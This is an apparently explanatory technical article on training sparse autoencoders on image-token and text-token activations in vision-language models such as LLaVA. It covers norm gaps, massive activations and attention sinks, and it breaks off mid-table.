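# Training Sparse Autoencoders on Image-Token Activations in Vision-Language Models

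## What is a sparse autoencoder trained on inside a vision-language model?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites the internal activations of a larger network as sums of a few directions from a learned dictionary. Researchers use SAEs because the individual units of a large network are hard to interpret. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a unit that fires for both cellphones and rulers. A common explanation, called the superposition hypothesis, is that a network represents more concepts than a layer has units, so each concept becomes a direction spread over many units, and the directions overlap. Researchers train an SAE on a large sample of activations to try to recover those directions.

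Most work on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) concerns language models, where every activation belongs to a piece of text. A vision-language model (VLM) takes an image and text as input and produces text. Its largest part is an ordinary language model, whose layers carry vectors that began as image patches or as words. An SAE trained on those layers' activations has to reconstruct both kinds of vector.

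### From an image and a question to one sequence

LLaVA, a family of open models, has about the simplest design of this kind. *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced LLaVA-1.5, which connects a CLIP vision encoder to a language model called Vicuna through a small two-layer network, the projector. CLIP's developers had trained it to give matching images and captions similar vectors. The language model, also called the language backbone, contains more than 95% of the parameters in the 7-billion-parameter model, according to *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models* (Neo, Ong and colleagues, 2024).

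Suppose a user supplies a photograph of a street and asks what colour the car is. The software makes the photograph square and resizes it to 336 × 336 pixels. The vision encoder divides it into a 24 × 24 grid of 576 patches, each 14 pixels wide, and outputs one vector per patch. Attention inside the encoder runs in both directions, so the vector for a patch of car door can also include information from the road and the sky.

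A projector maps these vectors to the width of the language model's word embeddings. *X-LLaVA* (2024), which builds on LLaVA-1.5, describes one configuration in which the encoder produces 576 vectors of 1,024 numbers each and the projector turns them into 576 vectors of 5,120 numbers. In the first LLaVA, described in *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023), the projector was a single matrix. Each projected vector takes up one position in the language model's input, called an image token.

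A tokenizer splits the question into word pieces, and the backbone looks up an embedding for each, which gives the text tokens. The image and text tokens then form one sequence. In LLaVA-1.5, the system prompt comes first, then the image, then the user's question, according to *LLaVA-Mini* (2025). An image token has the same width as a text token, but it does not stand for a word. Neo and colleagues point out that decoding the projector's output through the model's vocabulary gives nothing meaningful.

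From here on the backbone applies the same computation to every position. Each position $i$ carries a running vector, the residual stream, to which every layer adds the output of an attention step and of a feed-forward step:

$$h_i^{l} = h_i^{l-1} + a_i^{l} + m_i^{l}$$

Here $h_i^l$ is the vector after layer $l$, $a_i^l$ is the attention output, which carries information from other positions, and $m_i^l$ is the feed-forward output. An SAE in the backbone has to reconstruct $h_i^l$ at one layer and one position.

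Each position in the backbone can attend only to itself and earlier positions. LLaVA-1.5 places the image before the question, so the image tokens can't contain information about the question, but the question's tokens can contain information about the image. Asking a second question about the same image therefore adds new text-token activations to the training data, but the image-token activations are exact copies of the first set.

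How many vectors of each kind does this produce? Naghashyar, Batra and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning*, ran 50,000 image–question pairs from VQAv2, a standard set of short questions about pictures, through LLaVA-MORE, a LLaVA variant with a Llama 3.1 backbone. They obtained 28.4 million image-token activations and 3.2 million text-token activations per layer. That works out at roughly 64 text tokens per pair, and about nine image tokens for every text token. (They count 575 image tokens per picture, one fewer than the grid gives.)

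The number of tokens per image depends on the model. InternVL3.5 takes a 448 × 448 pixel image and merges each 2 × 2 block of patches into one token, which *Contextual inference from single objects in Vision-Language models* (2026) reports gives 256 image tokens for a single view. LLaVA-NeXT can encode up to five views of one image separately, at 576 tokens each, for a maximum of 2,880 in the configuration that *Don't Ask the LLM* (2026) uses.

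### The autoencoder and its variants

An SAE handles one activation at a time. It receives a vector $x$ of width $D$, with no access to the neighbouring positions and no label for whether the vector came from an image or from text. In the basic form, an encoder maps $x$ to a longer vector $z$ of $F$ non-negative numbers, and a decoder maps $z$ back to an approximation of $x$:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

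ReLU sets negative values to zero. Each entry of $z$, together with the matching column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, is a feature: the column is a direction in the residual stream, and the entry gives how strongly that direction is present on this token. The columns together make up the dictionary. Training minimizes

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_{j=1}^{F} z_j$$

averaged over a large number of activations. The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is an L1 penalty, which pushes most entries of $z$ to zero, and $\lambda$ sets the exchange rate between the two.

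In *Line of Sight*, Rajaram, Schwettmann and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs of this kind on LLaVA-NeXT. The dictionary had about 32,000 features, eight times the number of dimensions in the residual stream. They trained on 1.5 billion tokens, in shuffled batches of image and text activations.

The L1 penalty is meant to limit how many features are active, but it penalizes the size of their activations, so it shrinks every active feature towards zero and makes the reconstruction worse. The optimizer can also lower the penalty without changing $\hat{x}$ by making $z$ smaller and the decoder columns longer. The usual fix for this is to hold the columns at length one. Newer variants control the number of active features more directly.

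**TopK.** Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, keep the $k$ largest entries of $z$ on each token and set the rest to zero. This removes the need for a sparsity penalty, and in their tests on language models it reconstructed activations better than the ReLU version at equal sparsity.

**BatchTopK.** *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) applies the limit to a whole batch, keeping the largest $Bk$ activations across its $B$ tokens. In the paper's text experiments, some tokens had a single active feature and others had more than 80. At inference, a fixed threshold replaces the batch rule so that an input's features do not depend on the other inputs in its batch (*Understanding AI from the Inside*, 2026).

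A **JumpReLU** autoencoder learns a separate threshold for each feature. Activations below the threshold become zero, and those above it pass through unchanged. *Jumping Ahead* (2024) trains this version with a penalty on the number of active features. This count has no useful gradient, so the method uses an approximate gradient in a narrow window around each threshold.

The choice of SAE variant often depends on which SAEs already exist. In *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control*, Batra, Naghashyar and colleagues (2026) started from published SAEs for the text-only backbones, so they used TopK for LLaVA-MORE and InternVL3.5 and JumpReLU for PaliGemma 2.

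Two numbers describe how well an SAE does its job. L0 is the average number of features active on a token. Published values for VLMs differ widely: Rajaram and colleagues report an average of 5, while Naghashyar and colleagues fix $k$ at 50. The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) compares the SAE's error with the error of a trivial baseline that always outputs the mean activation $\bar{x}$:

$$\mathrm{FVU} = \frac{\sum_i \lVert x_i - \hat{x}_i \rVert_2^2}{\sum_i \lVert x_i - \bar{x} \rVert_2^2}$$

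An FVU of 0 means perfect reconstruction, and an FVU of 1 means the SAE does no better than predicting the mean activation. Some papers report explained variance, which is 1 minus FVU. L0 and FVU are mainly useful together, because allowing more active features almost always lowers the error. Good scores on both still don't guarantee that the SAE has found any structure. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide SAE with one active feature per token could reconstruct everything perfectly by giving each activation its own dictionary entry.

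A third quantity is the share of dead features, those that never or almost never fire. Gao and colleagues call a feature dead if it has not fired in 10 million tokens. They found that up to 90% of features were dead without countermeasures. To reduce this, they initialized the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and added an auxiliary loss that trains dead features to predict whatever the live ones fail to reconstruct. With both changes, only 7% of features were dead in their largest SAE, which had 16 million features.

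Their cutoff comes from text-only training and does not transfer directly to mixed image and text data. In the VQAv2 mixture above, 10 million tokens contain about nine million image tokens and one million text tokens. A feature that responds only to text therefore has about one million tokens on which it could activate, rather than 10 million, before it counts as dead.

### Vision encoder or language backbone?

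The SAE equations don't require activations from the language backbone. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on individual patch vectors inside CLIP and DINOv2, an encoder that learned from images without captions. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* mainly used CLIP's summary token, an extra position whose final vector represents the whole image. Its steering experiments instead used two random token vectors per image, and changing one feature was enough to insert a concept into LLaVA's answers or suppress it. *Co-Occurrence Priors Override Visual Spatial Evidence* (2026), a study of false alarms in construction-site hazard detection, trained SAEs at several points in a single model.

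| Work | Source of the activations | SAE type |
|---|---|---|
| Stevens and colleagues | Single patches in CLIP and DINOv2 | ReLU with L1 |
| *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* | Mainly CLIP's summary token | BatchTopK, with and without a nested dictionary |
| *Co-Occurrence Priors Override Visual Spatial Evidence* | One vision-encoder layer, the projector, three backbone layers | TopK |
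| Rajaram and colleagues | Five backbone layers of LLaVA-NeXT | ReLU with L1 |
| Naghashyar and colleagues | Backbone layers of LLaVA-MORE | TopK |
| Batra and colleagues | Backbone layers of LLaVA-MORE, PaliGemma 2 and InternVL3.5 | TopK or JumpReLU |

Training an SAE is easier in the vision encoder than in the backbone, because all the encoder's activations come from images and one can collect only patch tokens or only summary tokens. But the encoder processes the image before it is combined with the question. Studying how a VLM answers a question about a picture therefore requires an SAE in the backbone, where a single dictionary must represent both image and text tokens.

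### Why a text dictionary may not be enough

Good SAEs already exist for the text-only versions of several backbones, so a possible shortcut is to run one of them on the image tokens instead of training a new one.

Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025), in *How Visual Representations Map to Language Feature Space in Multimodal LLMs*, tested text SAEs on image tokens. They connected a CLIP encoder to Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google, through a linear projector, and trained only the projector. Because the language model never changed, its published text SAEs, Gemma Scope, still matched it exactly, so any misfit on image tokens had to come from the tokens themselves. They ran 5,000 examples through the model and compared each layer's reconstruction error and number of active features with a text-only baseline. They also asked GPT-4o whether the text descriptions of the most active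 features matched anything in the picture. All three measures converged only around layer 18 of 26. In earlier layers, the text SAEs described image tokens poorly.

The reconstruction result needs careful interpretation because Venhoff and colleagues measured raw squared error, which grows with vector length even if the SAE captures the same share of each vector, and image-token vectors tend to be long. The feature descriptions support the same conclusion and are less open to this objection. Training for most VLMs also fine-tunes the backbone, and the experiment doesn't show whether the result holds in that case.

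Rajaram and colleagues found a related mismatch in LLaVA-NeXT, whose backbone had been fine-tuned. They tried to change what the model described by adding directions to its image tokens. This worked when they computed the directions from the activations of other images, but directions computed from the corresponding words did no better than random ones.

Rajaram and colleagues cite a contrary result from Anthropic's Claude, in which an SAE trained only on text found multimodal features, including the well-known one for the Golden Gate Bridge. Features learned from text can therefore fire on images, but they may not cover most of what image tokens contain. The training loss rewards only directions that help reconstruct the activations in the training set, so training on text gives the SAE no incentive to learn a direction that only image patches use.

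Training on image tokens as well as text tokens creates three difficulties. Image tokens often have much larger norms than text tokens. A few tokens are outliers with extremely large values in a handful of dimensions. Image tokens also far outnumber text tokens, and the squared error is summed over all tokens with equal weight.

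## How do image-token activations differ from text-token activations?

For an SAE, the most important difference between image-token and text-token activations is length, because a squared-error loss gives long vectors more weight. The usual measure of length is the L2 norm, the square root of the sum of a vector's squared entries:

$$\lVert h \rVert_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_{d=1}^{D} h_d^2}$$

The norm gap is the difference in typical norm between image tokens and text tokens at the same layer.

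### Norms at the input to the backbone

*The Unseen Bias* (Li, Xue and colleagues, 2025) measured this gap in norm where the two modalities meet, using 1,000 examples from standard VLM benchmarks. The average norm is 29 for CLIP's output vectors and 72 for those of SigLIP, a similar encoder from Google. The text embeddings of Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and Llama 3.2 average between 0.8 and 1.4. These embeddings also have about three times as many dimensions, which would normally increase their norm, so width does not explain the gap.

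The projector could remove this difference. The table gives the average norms that Li and colleagues found before and after the projector in four released models, with standard deviations for the vectors that enter the backbone. The last column is the image norm after the projector divided by the text norm.

| Model | Image, before projector | Image, after projector | Text embeddings | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
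| LLaVA-1.5 | 28.7 | 40.0 ± 45.6 | 1.08 | 37 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 3,484 | 56.9 ± 25.7 | 0.86 | 66 |
| Kimi-VL | 138 | 4.8 ± 2.2 | 0.85 | 5.6 |
| GLM-4.1V | 47.4 | 4.6 ± 2.0 | 0.80 | 5.7 |

Image-token vectors are longer than text-token vectors in all four models, but the size of the gap varies by a factor of more than ten. LLaVA-1.5's projector lengthens the image-token vectors, while Qwen2.5-VL's shrinks them about sixtyfold and still leaves the largest gap of the four.

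The standard deviation of LLaVA-1.5's image-token norms is larger than their mean. Since a norm can't be negative, some image tokens must have far larger norms than the rest, and the typical image token probably has a norm below 40. A ratio of medians would describe the typical token better than the table's ratio of means.

Multimodal training can also lengthen the text embeddings slightly. Li and colleagues compared two Qwen VLMs with the text-only models they came from. In Qwen2.5-VL, the mean norm over the vocabulary rose from 0.80 to 0.90. In Qwen2-VL, it hardly changed (0.69 to 0.68), and the only clear outliers were the two markers that open and close an image. Their norms were 2.5 and 2.3, while no embedding in the text-only model exceeded 1.03. Li and colleagues interpret the longer embeddings as compensation for the gap. If they are right, the compensation is very small, since text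 embeddings grew by 12% in a model whose image tokens are about 60 times as long.

### Norms inside the backbone

Most SAEs in VLMs are trained on activations from a middle layer, so the gap between image and text tokens matters beyond the input. In *LATENTLENS*, Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026) measured norms across depth in nine models, which they built by pairing each of three language models (OLMo-7B, Qwen2-7B and Llama 3 8B) with each of three vision encoders (CLIP, SigLIP and DINOv2). They trained only a three-layer projector, using image captions. Image tokens had larger norms than text tokens in all nine models, often by one to two orders of magnitude.

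The maximum norms depended heavily on the language model. In the OLMo models, the longest vectors, image or text, had norms around 1,000. With Llama 3 and Qwen2, the longest image tokens exceeded 100,000 in some pairings with vision encoders. DINOv2 produced the longest image tokens with every language model. These maxima describe extreme tokens in models with frozen backbones, so they aren't necessarily typical of a released VLM.

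The difference in norm between image and text tokens doesn't always last through the whole network. In *Implicit Multimodal Alignment*, Shukor and Cord (2024) measured the median norm after each layer of a frozen Vicuna backbone. Image tokens had larger norms at every layer when the projector was trained on one dataset at a time, but clearly larger norms only in the first layers when it was trained on LLaVA-1.5's mixture of tasks. By contrast, Fan, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?*, found that image tokens had larger norms across depth in the original LLaVA-1.5, whose training also updates the backbone.

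The gap in norm between image and text tokens can shrink with depth simply because the layers add to both. Suppose a text token enters with norm 1 and an image token with norm 40, and the layers add to each a total update of norm 50 at right angles to the starting vector. The text token ends with norm 50 and the image token with norm 64. The image token's norm was 40 times as large and is now less than a third larger, even though it grew. How deep the gap persists therefore depends on the image tokens' starting norm and how much the layers add, so anyone training an SAE has to measure the gap at the layer they use.

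Image and text tokens can differ in norm in the query, key and value vectors that attention computes, as well as in the residual stream. *OScaR* (Su, Yang et al., 2026) reports that in some multimodal models these vectors have similar norms within each modality but very different norms between modalities. The paper is about memory compression, but its findings suggest that an SAE trained on attention vectors could also face a norm gap.

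### Why image tokens start out long

The gap in vector length begins in the vision encoder. CLIP and SigLIP are deep transformers in which each layer adds to a running vector, and these vectors tend to grow longer with depth. Training on images and captions doesn't push them toward the length of the word embeddings in whatever language model is later connected to the encoder.

Training does little to constrain the scale of the projector's outputs, because nearly all current language models use a pre-norm design, in which each attention or feed-forward step first rescales its input to a standard length. Doubling the length of every image-token vector would leave the rescaled input to the first attention step practically unchanged. The extra length matters only when the model adds that step's output back to the original vector.

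An ablation by Li and colleagues shows that this pressure is weak. They added a normalization layer after the projector, with a learned gain for each dimension that sets the output scale. In one version, the gains started at 1 and still averaged 0.96 after the first stage of training, which corresponds to an image-token norm of about 53. In the other, the gains started at the scale of the text embeddings, and training raised that scale only to about 2.3. The scale after this stage therefore depended mostly on the starting scale.

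A normalization layer inside the projector doesn't guarantee matching norms. Qwen2.5-VL, Kimi-VL and GLM-4.1V all have one, but the average norm of Qwen2.5-VL's image tokens is 12 times that of GLM-4.1V's.

### Why long vectors change slowly

The pre-norm design also affects what happens to an image token after it enters the backbone. One step of the network computes

$$h^{\text{new}} = h + F(\mathrm{Norm}(h)), \qquad \mathrm{Norm}(h) = \frac{h}{\sqrt{\lVert h \rVert_2^2 / D + \epsilon}} \odot g$$

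where $F$ is an attention or feed-forward step, $g$ is a learned gain for each dimension and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. This is RMSNorm, the version that Llama and many other models use. Because $F$ receives only the rescaled vector, the size of its output doesn't grow with the length of $h$. A long vector gets an update of limited size, just as a short one does.

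Li and colleagues derive how far such an update turns the vector. Let the update have length $C$ and make an angle $\phi$ with $h$. The part of the update along $h$ has length $C\cos\phi$ and only stretches or shrinks the vector. The part at right angles to $h$ has length $C\sin\phi$ and changes its direction. The vector therefore turns by an angle $\theta$ with

$$\tan\theta = \frac{C \sin\phi}{\lVert h \rVert_2 + C\cos\phi}$$

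At LLaVA-1.5's average norms, an update of length 1 at right angles to a token's vector turns a text token (norm 1.08) by about 43 degrees and an image token (norm 40) by 1.4 degrees. This example assumes, as the derivation does, that both tokens receive updates of the same size at the same angle, but the architecture doesn't enforce this.

Measurements mostly agree with the prediction. Li and colleagues computed the cosine similarity between each token's vectors at consecutive layers, which is 1 if the direction stays the same and 0 if the vectors are at right angles. Image tokens changed direction less than text tokens in all four models in the table above. The difference was largest in LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2.5-VL, the two models with the largest norm gaps.

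They also tested whether norm is the cause by training LLaVA-style models with and without the extra normalization layer, initializing the layer's gains to the text scale. With the layer, image tokens stayed close to text tokens in norm throughout the network, and the two modalities changed at more similar rates. This is stronger evidence than the comparison between released models, which differ in many ways besides their norms.

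How much image-token activations change across layers depends partly on whether the language-model backbone was frozen during training. In the frozen models of Krojer and colleagues, the cosine similarity between text tokens and their input embeddings often fell below 0.4 by layer 4, while the same measure for image tokens often stayed above 0.8 through the middle layers. In Qwen2-VL, whose developers also trained the language model at some stages, the similarity of image tokens to their input fell from 0.96 in the early layers to 0.10 at the end.

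| Work | Models | Backbone | Change of image tokens with depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shukor and Cord | Vicuna with newly trained projectors | Frozen | Much less than text |
| Krojer and colleagues | Nine pairings | Frozen | Much less than text |
| Krojer and colleagues | Qwen2-VL | Fine-tuned | Slower than text, but large by the last layer |
| Li and colleagues | LLaVA-1.5, Qwen2.5-VL, Kimi-VL, GLM-4.1V | Fine-tuned | Less than text, especially where the norm gap is wide |
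| Li and colleagues | Ovis 2.5 | Fine-tuned | About the same as text |
| Fan and colleagues | LLaVA-1.5 | Fine-tuned | Less than text in the shallow layers |

So image-token activations change slowly across layers even when the backbone is fine-tuned, though they change most slowly when it is frozen. In a late layer of a fine-tuned model, an SAE may be trained on image tokens that the backbone has thoroughly transformed.

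Ovis 2.5 is the exception. It keeps a learned vocabulary of visual vectors with an average norm of 64, compared with 1.38 for its text embeddings. By the formula, its image tokens should change direction far more slowly than its text tokens, but Li and colleagues found nearly the same rate of change in both. They suggest that the visual vocabulary somehow prevents the slowdown. A simpler explanation may be that the image tokens entering the backbone have norms much lower than 64. Ovis builds each one as a weighted mix of vocabulary entries, and mixing vectors that point in different directions produces a shorter vector.

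Fan and colleagues instead conclude that the projector gives image tokens large norms so that they pass mostly unchanged through early layers that have nothing useful to add. When the team multiplied LLaVA-1.5's image tokens by 0.01 before the first layer, the early layers changed image tokens about as much as text tokens, but the model understood images less well.

The first result fits the formula well. The conclusion about purpose is harder to accept, because Fan and colleagues report no retraining for this test, and any trained network may do worse on inputs at a hundredth of their usual scale. When Li and colleagues trained models with short image tokens from the start, average benchmark scores rose with a Llama backbone. With a Qwen backbone, several image benchmarks got worse until Li and colleagues also corrected for the weak gradients caused by the small gains. VLMs don't seem to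 need long image tokens, even though these pass through the early layers almost unchanged.

### Long in every dimension

A vector can be long because all its entries are fairly large or because a few are enormous. To check which was the case, Krojer and colleagues plotted the 3,584 or 4,096 entries of the single longest image token from each of their nine pairings. The entries were roughly Gaussian in every case, with a standard deviation of about 10 to 20 in the OLMo models and between about 1,700 and 11,000 in the Llama 3 and Qwen2 models.

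This distinguishes the norm gap from massive activations, which are extreme values in a few fixed dimensions. *See What You Are Told* (2025) found them on image tokens irrelevant to the question. In a Gaussian vector with 4,096 entries, the largest entry typically contributes about 0.3% of the squared length. Deleting the few largest entries would therefore hardly shorten the vector, while dividing the whole vector by its norm would remove the excess length completely. With a massive activation, a few dimensions can contribute most of the squared length, so deleting them removes most of the excess.

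The check covers only nine tokens, all from models with frozen backbones. It shows that image tokens can have very large norms without a few dominant dimensions, but it doesn't show that all large-norm image tokens are like this. Shukor and Cord also found image tokens with massive norms in their frozen models, alongside the general difference in medians. An SAE may have to handle both effects in the same layer.

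### Repetition among image tokens

Fan and colleagues found that image-token activations in LLaVA-1.5 are more repetitive than one would expect from neighbouring patches looking alike, as they do in areas of sky or road. They grouped each image's tokens, putting two together when their cosine similarity was at least 0.9. The largest group held around 30% of the tokens, or about 170 of the 576. Across 10,000 photographs, the average direction of this group was almost the same, with a similarity above 0.98 between images.

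These tokens therefore carry almost no information about the particular picture. Fan and colleagues call them dead tokens because they also receive little attention. (Dead tokens are inputs, unrelated to an SAE's dead features.) Removing them raised LLaVA-1.5's average benchmark score from 52.7 to 53.7, with nearly all of the gain on tasks that require locating an object. About another 10% of the tokens are attention sinks, which are also similar across images. The remaining 60% or so vary with the picture's content.

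Even the tokens that are not dead seem to share much of their information. When Fan and colleagues removed the same number of these tokens at random, roughly two-fifths of the potentially useful ones, the average score fell by only 2.6 points, to 50.1. One likely reason is that attention inside the vision encoder has already spread information about an object over several patches.

An SAE's training data is therefore less varied than the number of image tokens suggests. Naghashyar and colleagues collected 28.4 million image-token activations from LLaVA-MORE. If 30% of them were dead in this sense, about 8.5 million would be near-copies of one direction, more than twice the number of text-token activations. A single feature could account for most of what these near-copies contain.

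That estimate may not hold for other models. The dead tokens form late in the CLIP encoder, around layer 21. Fan and colleagues found no such repetitive groups in Qwen2.5-VL, InternVL3 or Qwen3-VL. They attribute the difference to newer vision encoders that produce more varied vectors.

### How many image tokens carry object meaning?

Even among tokens that vary with the picture, few can be read directly as the name of an object. Fan and colleagues used cosine similarity to find the word pieces in the backbone's input vocabulary closest to each image token. For photographs with labelled objects, they checked whether tokens inside an object's bounding box matched its label. About 2% did at the input. The share rose over the first few layers and settled around 10% after layer 7. Among all image tokens, including those outside the boxes, the share peaked below 7%.

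This test is strict, since a patch showing a car's wheel fails if its nearest word is "wheel" and the label is "car". Bounding boxes also include background, so some tokens in the box show no part of the object. The result means that few image tokens have the object's label as their nearest word, but the other 93% may still carry information.

Krojer and colleagues found a much higher percentage with a more lenient test. Their method, LatentLens, compares an image token with the vectors that words have in the context of real captions, taken from several layers of the language model. GPT-5 then judged whether any of the five nearest words related to the patch or to something elsewhere in the image. Averaged over 15 VLMs and all the layers tested, 68% of image tokens had at least one related word. Comparing image tokens with the input vocabulary instead, as the stricter study did, lowered this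 to 32% with the same judge.

Some of that 68% passed because the judge was lenient. Even with a projector trained on only 800 examples, about 12% of tokens passed, and the judge agreed with human annotators well but not perfectly. Still, chance matches can't explain the gap between 12% and 68%, so most image tokens do seem to carry some readable content. In two large released models, Qwen2.5-VL-32B and LLaVA-NeXT-34B, only about a third of image tokens passed.

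A single image token can also carry several kinds of content at once. Fan and colleagues made test images in which an object fitted exactly into one patch. The model recognized six objects, and for five of them it also answered questions about colour and number correctly. The sample is tiny, but the result fits the assumption behind SAEs that one activation is a sum of several features. A dictionary trained on image tokens will therefore probably need features for colour, texture, position and the rest of the scene, and object names may not make up most of it.

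### Separate regions of the same space

Finally, image and text activations differ in direction. Shukor and Cord averaged the image tokens and the text tokens of each example and compared the averages by cosine similarity. Averages from the same modality were far more similar than averages from different modalities. They describe each modality as occupying a narrow cone, meaning that its vectors all point in broadly the same direction. The two cones move somewhat closer in the middle and later layers but are still separate at layer 24 of Vicuna's 32.

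Krojer and colleagues report that when an image token enters the language model, the text vectors closest to it usually come from the model's middle layers, around layers 8 to 16. They call this the Mid-Layer Leap and found it in six released models as well as in their own. In Qwen2-VL, the released model they examined most closely, the closest text vectors came from layer 4. They attribute the effect to the vision encoder, which has already combined information from across the image, so an image token arrives in a state that a text token reaches only after several layers of attention.

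Image-token activations in early layers may look more like text-token activations from much later layers. This may help explain why text SAEs fitted image tokens so poorly in the early layers of Venhoff and colleagues' model, since a text SAE for layer 2, for example, is trained on text-token activations from layer 2.

Image tokens can also be far from their nearest text vectors, even when those neighbours make sense. At layer 16 of the Llama 3 and Qwen2 models with a CLIP encoder, the cosine similarity between an image token and its nearest text vector clustered around two values, one between 0.15 and 0.2 and the other between 0.35 and 0.4. Squaring a cosine similarity gives the share of a vector's squared length that lies along the other vector, so even in the better-matched cluster, the nearest text vector accounts for only 12% to 16% of the image token's squared length. An SAE can combine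 many text directions and would capture more than that, but much of the image token could still lie along directions that an SAE trained only on text would never learn.

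## What are massive activations, and which image tokens carry them?

A massive activation is a single entry in a token's vector that is far larger than a typical entry. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen et al., 2024) introduced the term, with a working definition that requires an absolute value above 100 and at least about 1,000 times the median absolute value in the same layer. Unlike the norm gap, massive activations typically affect only a few dimensions of a few tokens.

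### Constants stored in a few tokens

The main example in Sun and colleagues' paper is LLaMA-2-7B, a text-only model. Its massive activations appear only in dimensions 1415 and 2533, and only on the first token and the first full stop or line break. A short sentence produces about 40,000 activations per layer, of which at most four are massive. The largest is around 2,600, while the median across all activations in the layer is 0.2. The massive activations appear abruptly in layer 2 and barely change until layer 30.

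The values also hardly depend on the text. Across 100 passages, the largest averaged 2,557, with a standard deviation of 141. When Sun and colleagues set the massive activations to zero in the layer where they first appear, average accuracy on five benchmarks fell from 69% to 37%. Setting them to their average values instead left accuracy unchanged. The model therefore depends on these values, but it uses them as constants, much like the bias term in a linear layer.

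Vision encoders can have massive activations too. Sun and colleagues found them in the large versions of CLIP and DINOv2, where they appear in fixed dimensions but on patches that vary from image to image. They found none in MAE, an encoder trained to fill in hidden patches, though one of its dimensions has large values on every token. An SAE can handle that much more easily, because its decoder bias can account for a value that all tokens share, but not for a value that appears on only one token in several hundred.

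### Massive activations are not attention sinks

Massive activations often produce attention sinks, which are tokens that draw much attention while carrying little content. If one or two entries of a token's vector are enormous, rescaling the vector before attention leaves the other entries close to zero, so the token sends nearly the same vector to every token that attends to it. Sun and colleagues trained a small GPT-2 model with an extra learned key and value in each attention head, which gave the model a constant to attend to. That model developed no massive activations.

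Massive activations and attention sinks can still occur without each other. *Mind the Spike* (Ngnawé, Pequignot and colleagues, 2026) measured them separately in 25 VLMs. It counted an image token as a sink if, in at least one deep layer, the token received at least 30% of the attention from later text tokens to the image. In nine of the ten models whose image tokens develop massive activations, about 97% of the forward passes with a massive activation also had a sink, nearly always on the same token. In Molmo2-8B, only 24% to 34% did. In PaliGemma 2, 47 of 300 captioning passes had a sink but no massive activation, and in Pixtral-12B, suppressing the massive activation did not remove the sink.

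An attention sink with an ordinary activation vector causes no special trouble in SAE training, because the loss doesn't depend on attention. Selecting outliers by attention would remove some harmless tokens and miss some with extreme activations.

### Tokens that arrive large from the vision encoder

*To Sink or Not to Sink* (Luo, Fan and colleagues, 2025) traced outlier image tokens in LLaVA-1.5-7B to two sources. The vision encoder produces some, which the projector passes on to the language model, and the language model creates others in its own layers.

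Luo and colleagues flag every patch whose vector has a norm of at least 100 inside the vision encoder. Most patches have norms below 60, and typically three to five per image exceed 100. Inside the language model, the flagged tokens have large values in dimensions 982, 2494 and 3263, while LLaMA-2's own massive activations appear in different dimensions. Each flagged token receives 1.13% of the output tokens' attention on average, compared with 0.15% for an ordinary image token.

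Some newer models contain more extreme activations. In Molmo2-8B, Ngnawé and colleagues found three image tokens that enter the language model with a value of about 45,000, compared with a layer median below 1. These tokens occupy the same three positions in every image, and their values are massive in thousands of dimensions. The largest value hardly changes through the model's 36 layers, so an SAE at any depth would encounter it. In Pixtral-12B, five to seven tokens per image reach the language model with norms about 200 times that of an ordinary token.

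### Spikes written inside the language model

The second route starts with image tokens that look ordinary when they enter the backbone. *See What You Are Told* reports that in LLaVA-1.5-7B some of them acquire large values in dimensions 1415 and 2533, the same two as in LLaMA-2-7B. LLaVA's backbone, Vicuna, is a fine-tuned LLaMA model. The affected tokens lie mostly in the image background. The paper concludes that image and text tokens become sinks through the same mechanism, inherited from the language model.

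To detect these tokens, the paper compares the largest value in the inherited dimensions with the root mean square of the token's own entries. Ngnawé and colleagues instead return to the 2024 definition and compare the value with the median of the whole layer. With $S$ for the inherited dimensions, the two ratios are

$$\phi_i = \frac{\max_{d \in S} |x_i[d]|}{\sqrt{\lVert x_i \rVert_2^2 / D}}, \qquad \Psi_i = \frac{\max_{d \in S} |x_i[d]|}{\mathrm{median}_{j,k}\, |x_j[k]|}$$

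*See What You Are Told* flags tokens with $\phi \geq 20$. Ngnawé and colleagues require $\Psi \geq 1{,}000$ and an absolute value of at least 100. They exclude tokens that enter the backbone with a value of 100 or more already in the inherited dimensions, so that they count only spikes the language model produces itself.

The choice of rule greatly affects how many tokens are selected. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, $\phi \geq 20$ selects 1.3% of image tokens, but in 21 of the 25 models it selects between 83% and 100%. In those models the inherited dimension is somewhat raised on every image token, which is enough to meet the threshold. Applying the LLaVA-1.5 rule to Qwen3-VL and discarding the flagged tokens would therefore remove almost the entire image. By contrast, $\Psi \geq 1{,}000$ never selected more than 1% of tokens on average in any model. The ratio $\phi$ cannot exceed $\sqrt{D}$, because $\phi^2/D$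 is the share of the token's squared length in that one dimension. At a width of 4,096, a threshold of 20 corresponds to a share of just under 10%.

By this stricter rule, ten of the 25 models formed spikes on at least some of 300 photographs. The table shows a selection. Ngnawé and colleagues number layers from 0.

| Model | Images with a spike | Largest $\Psi$ | Layer that writes the text spike | Layer that writes the image spike |
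|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 0% | 877 | 1 | None |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0% | 237 | 3 | None |
| PaliGemma 2-3B | 0% | 200 | Builds up gradually | None |
| Idefics3-8B (Llama 3.1 backbone) | 0% | 29 | 1 | None |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 52% | 5,278 | 6 | 38 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 13% | 21,292 | 6 | 16 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 62% | 32,050 | 6 | 16 |
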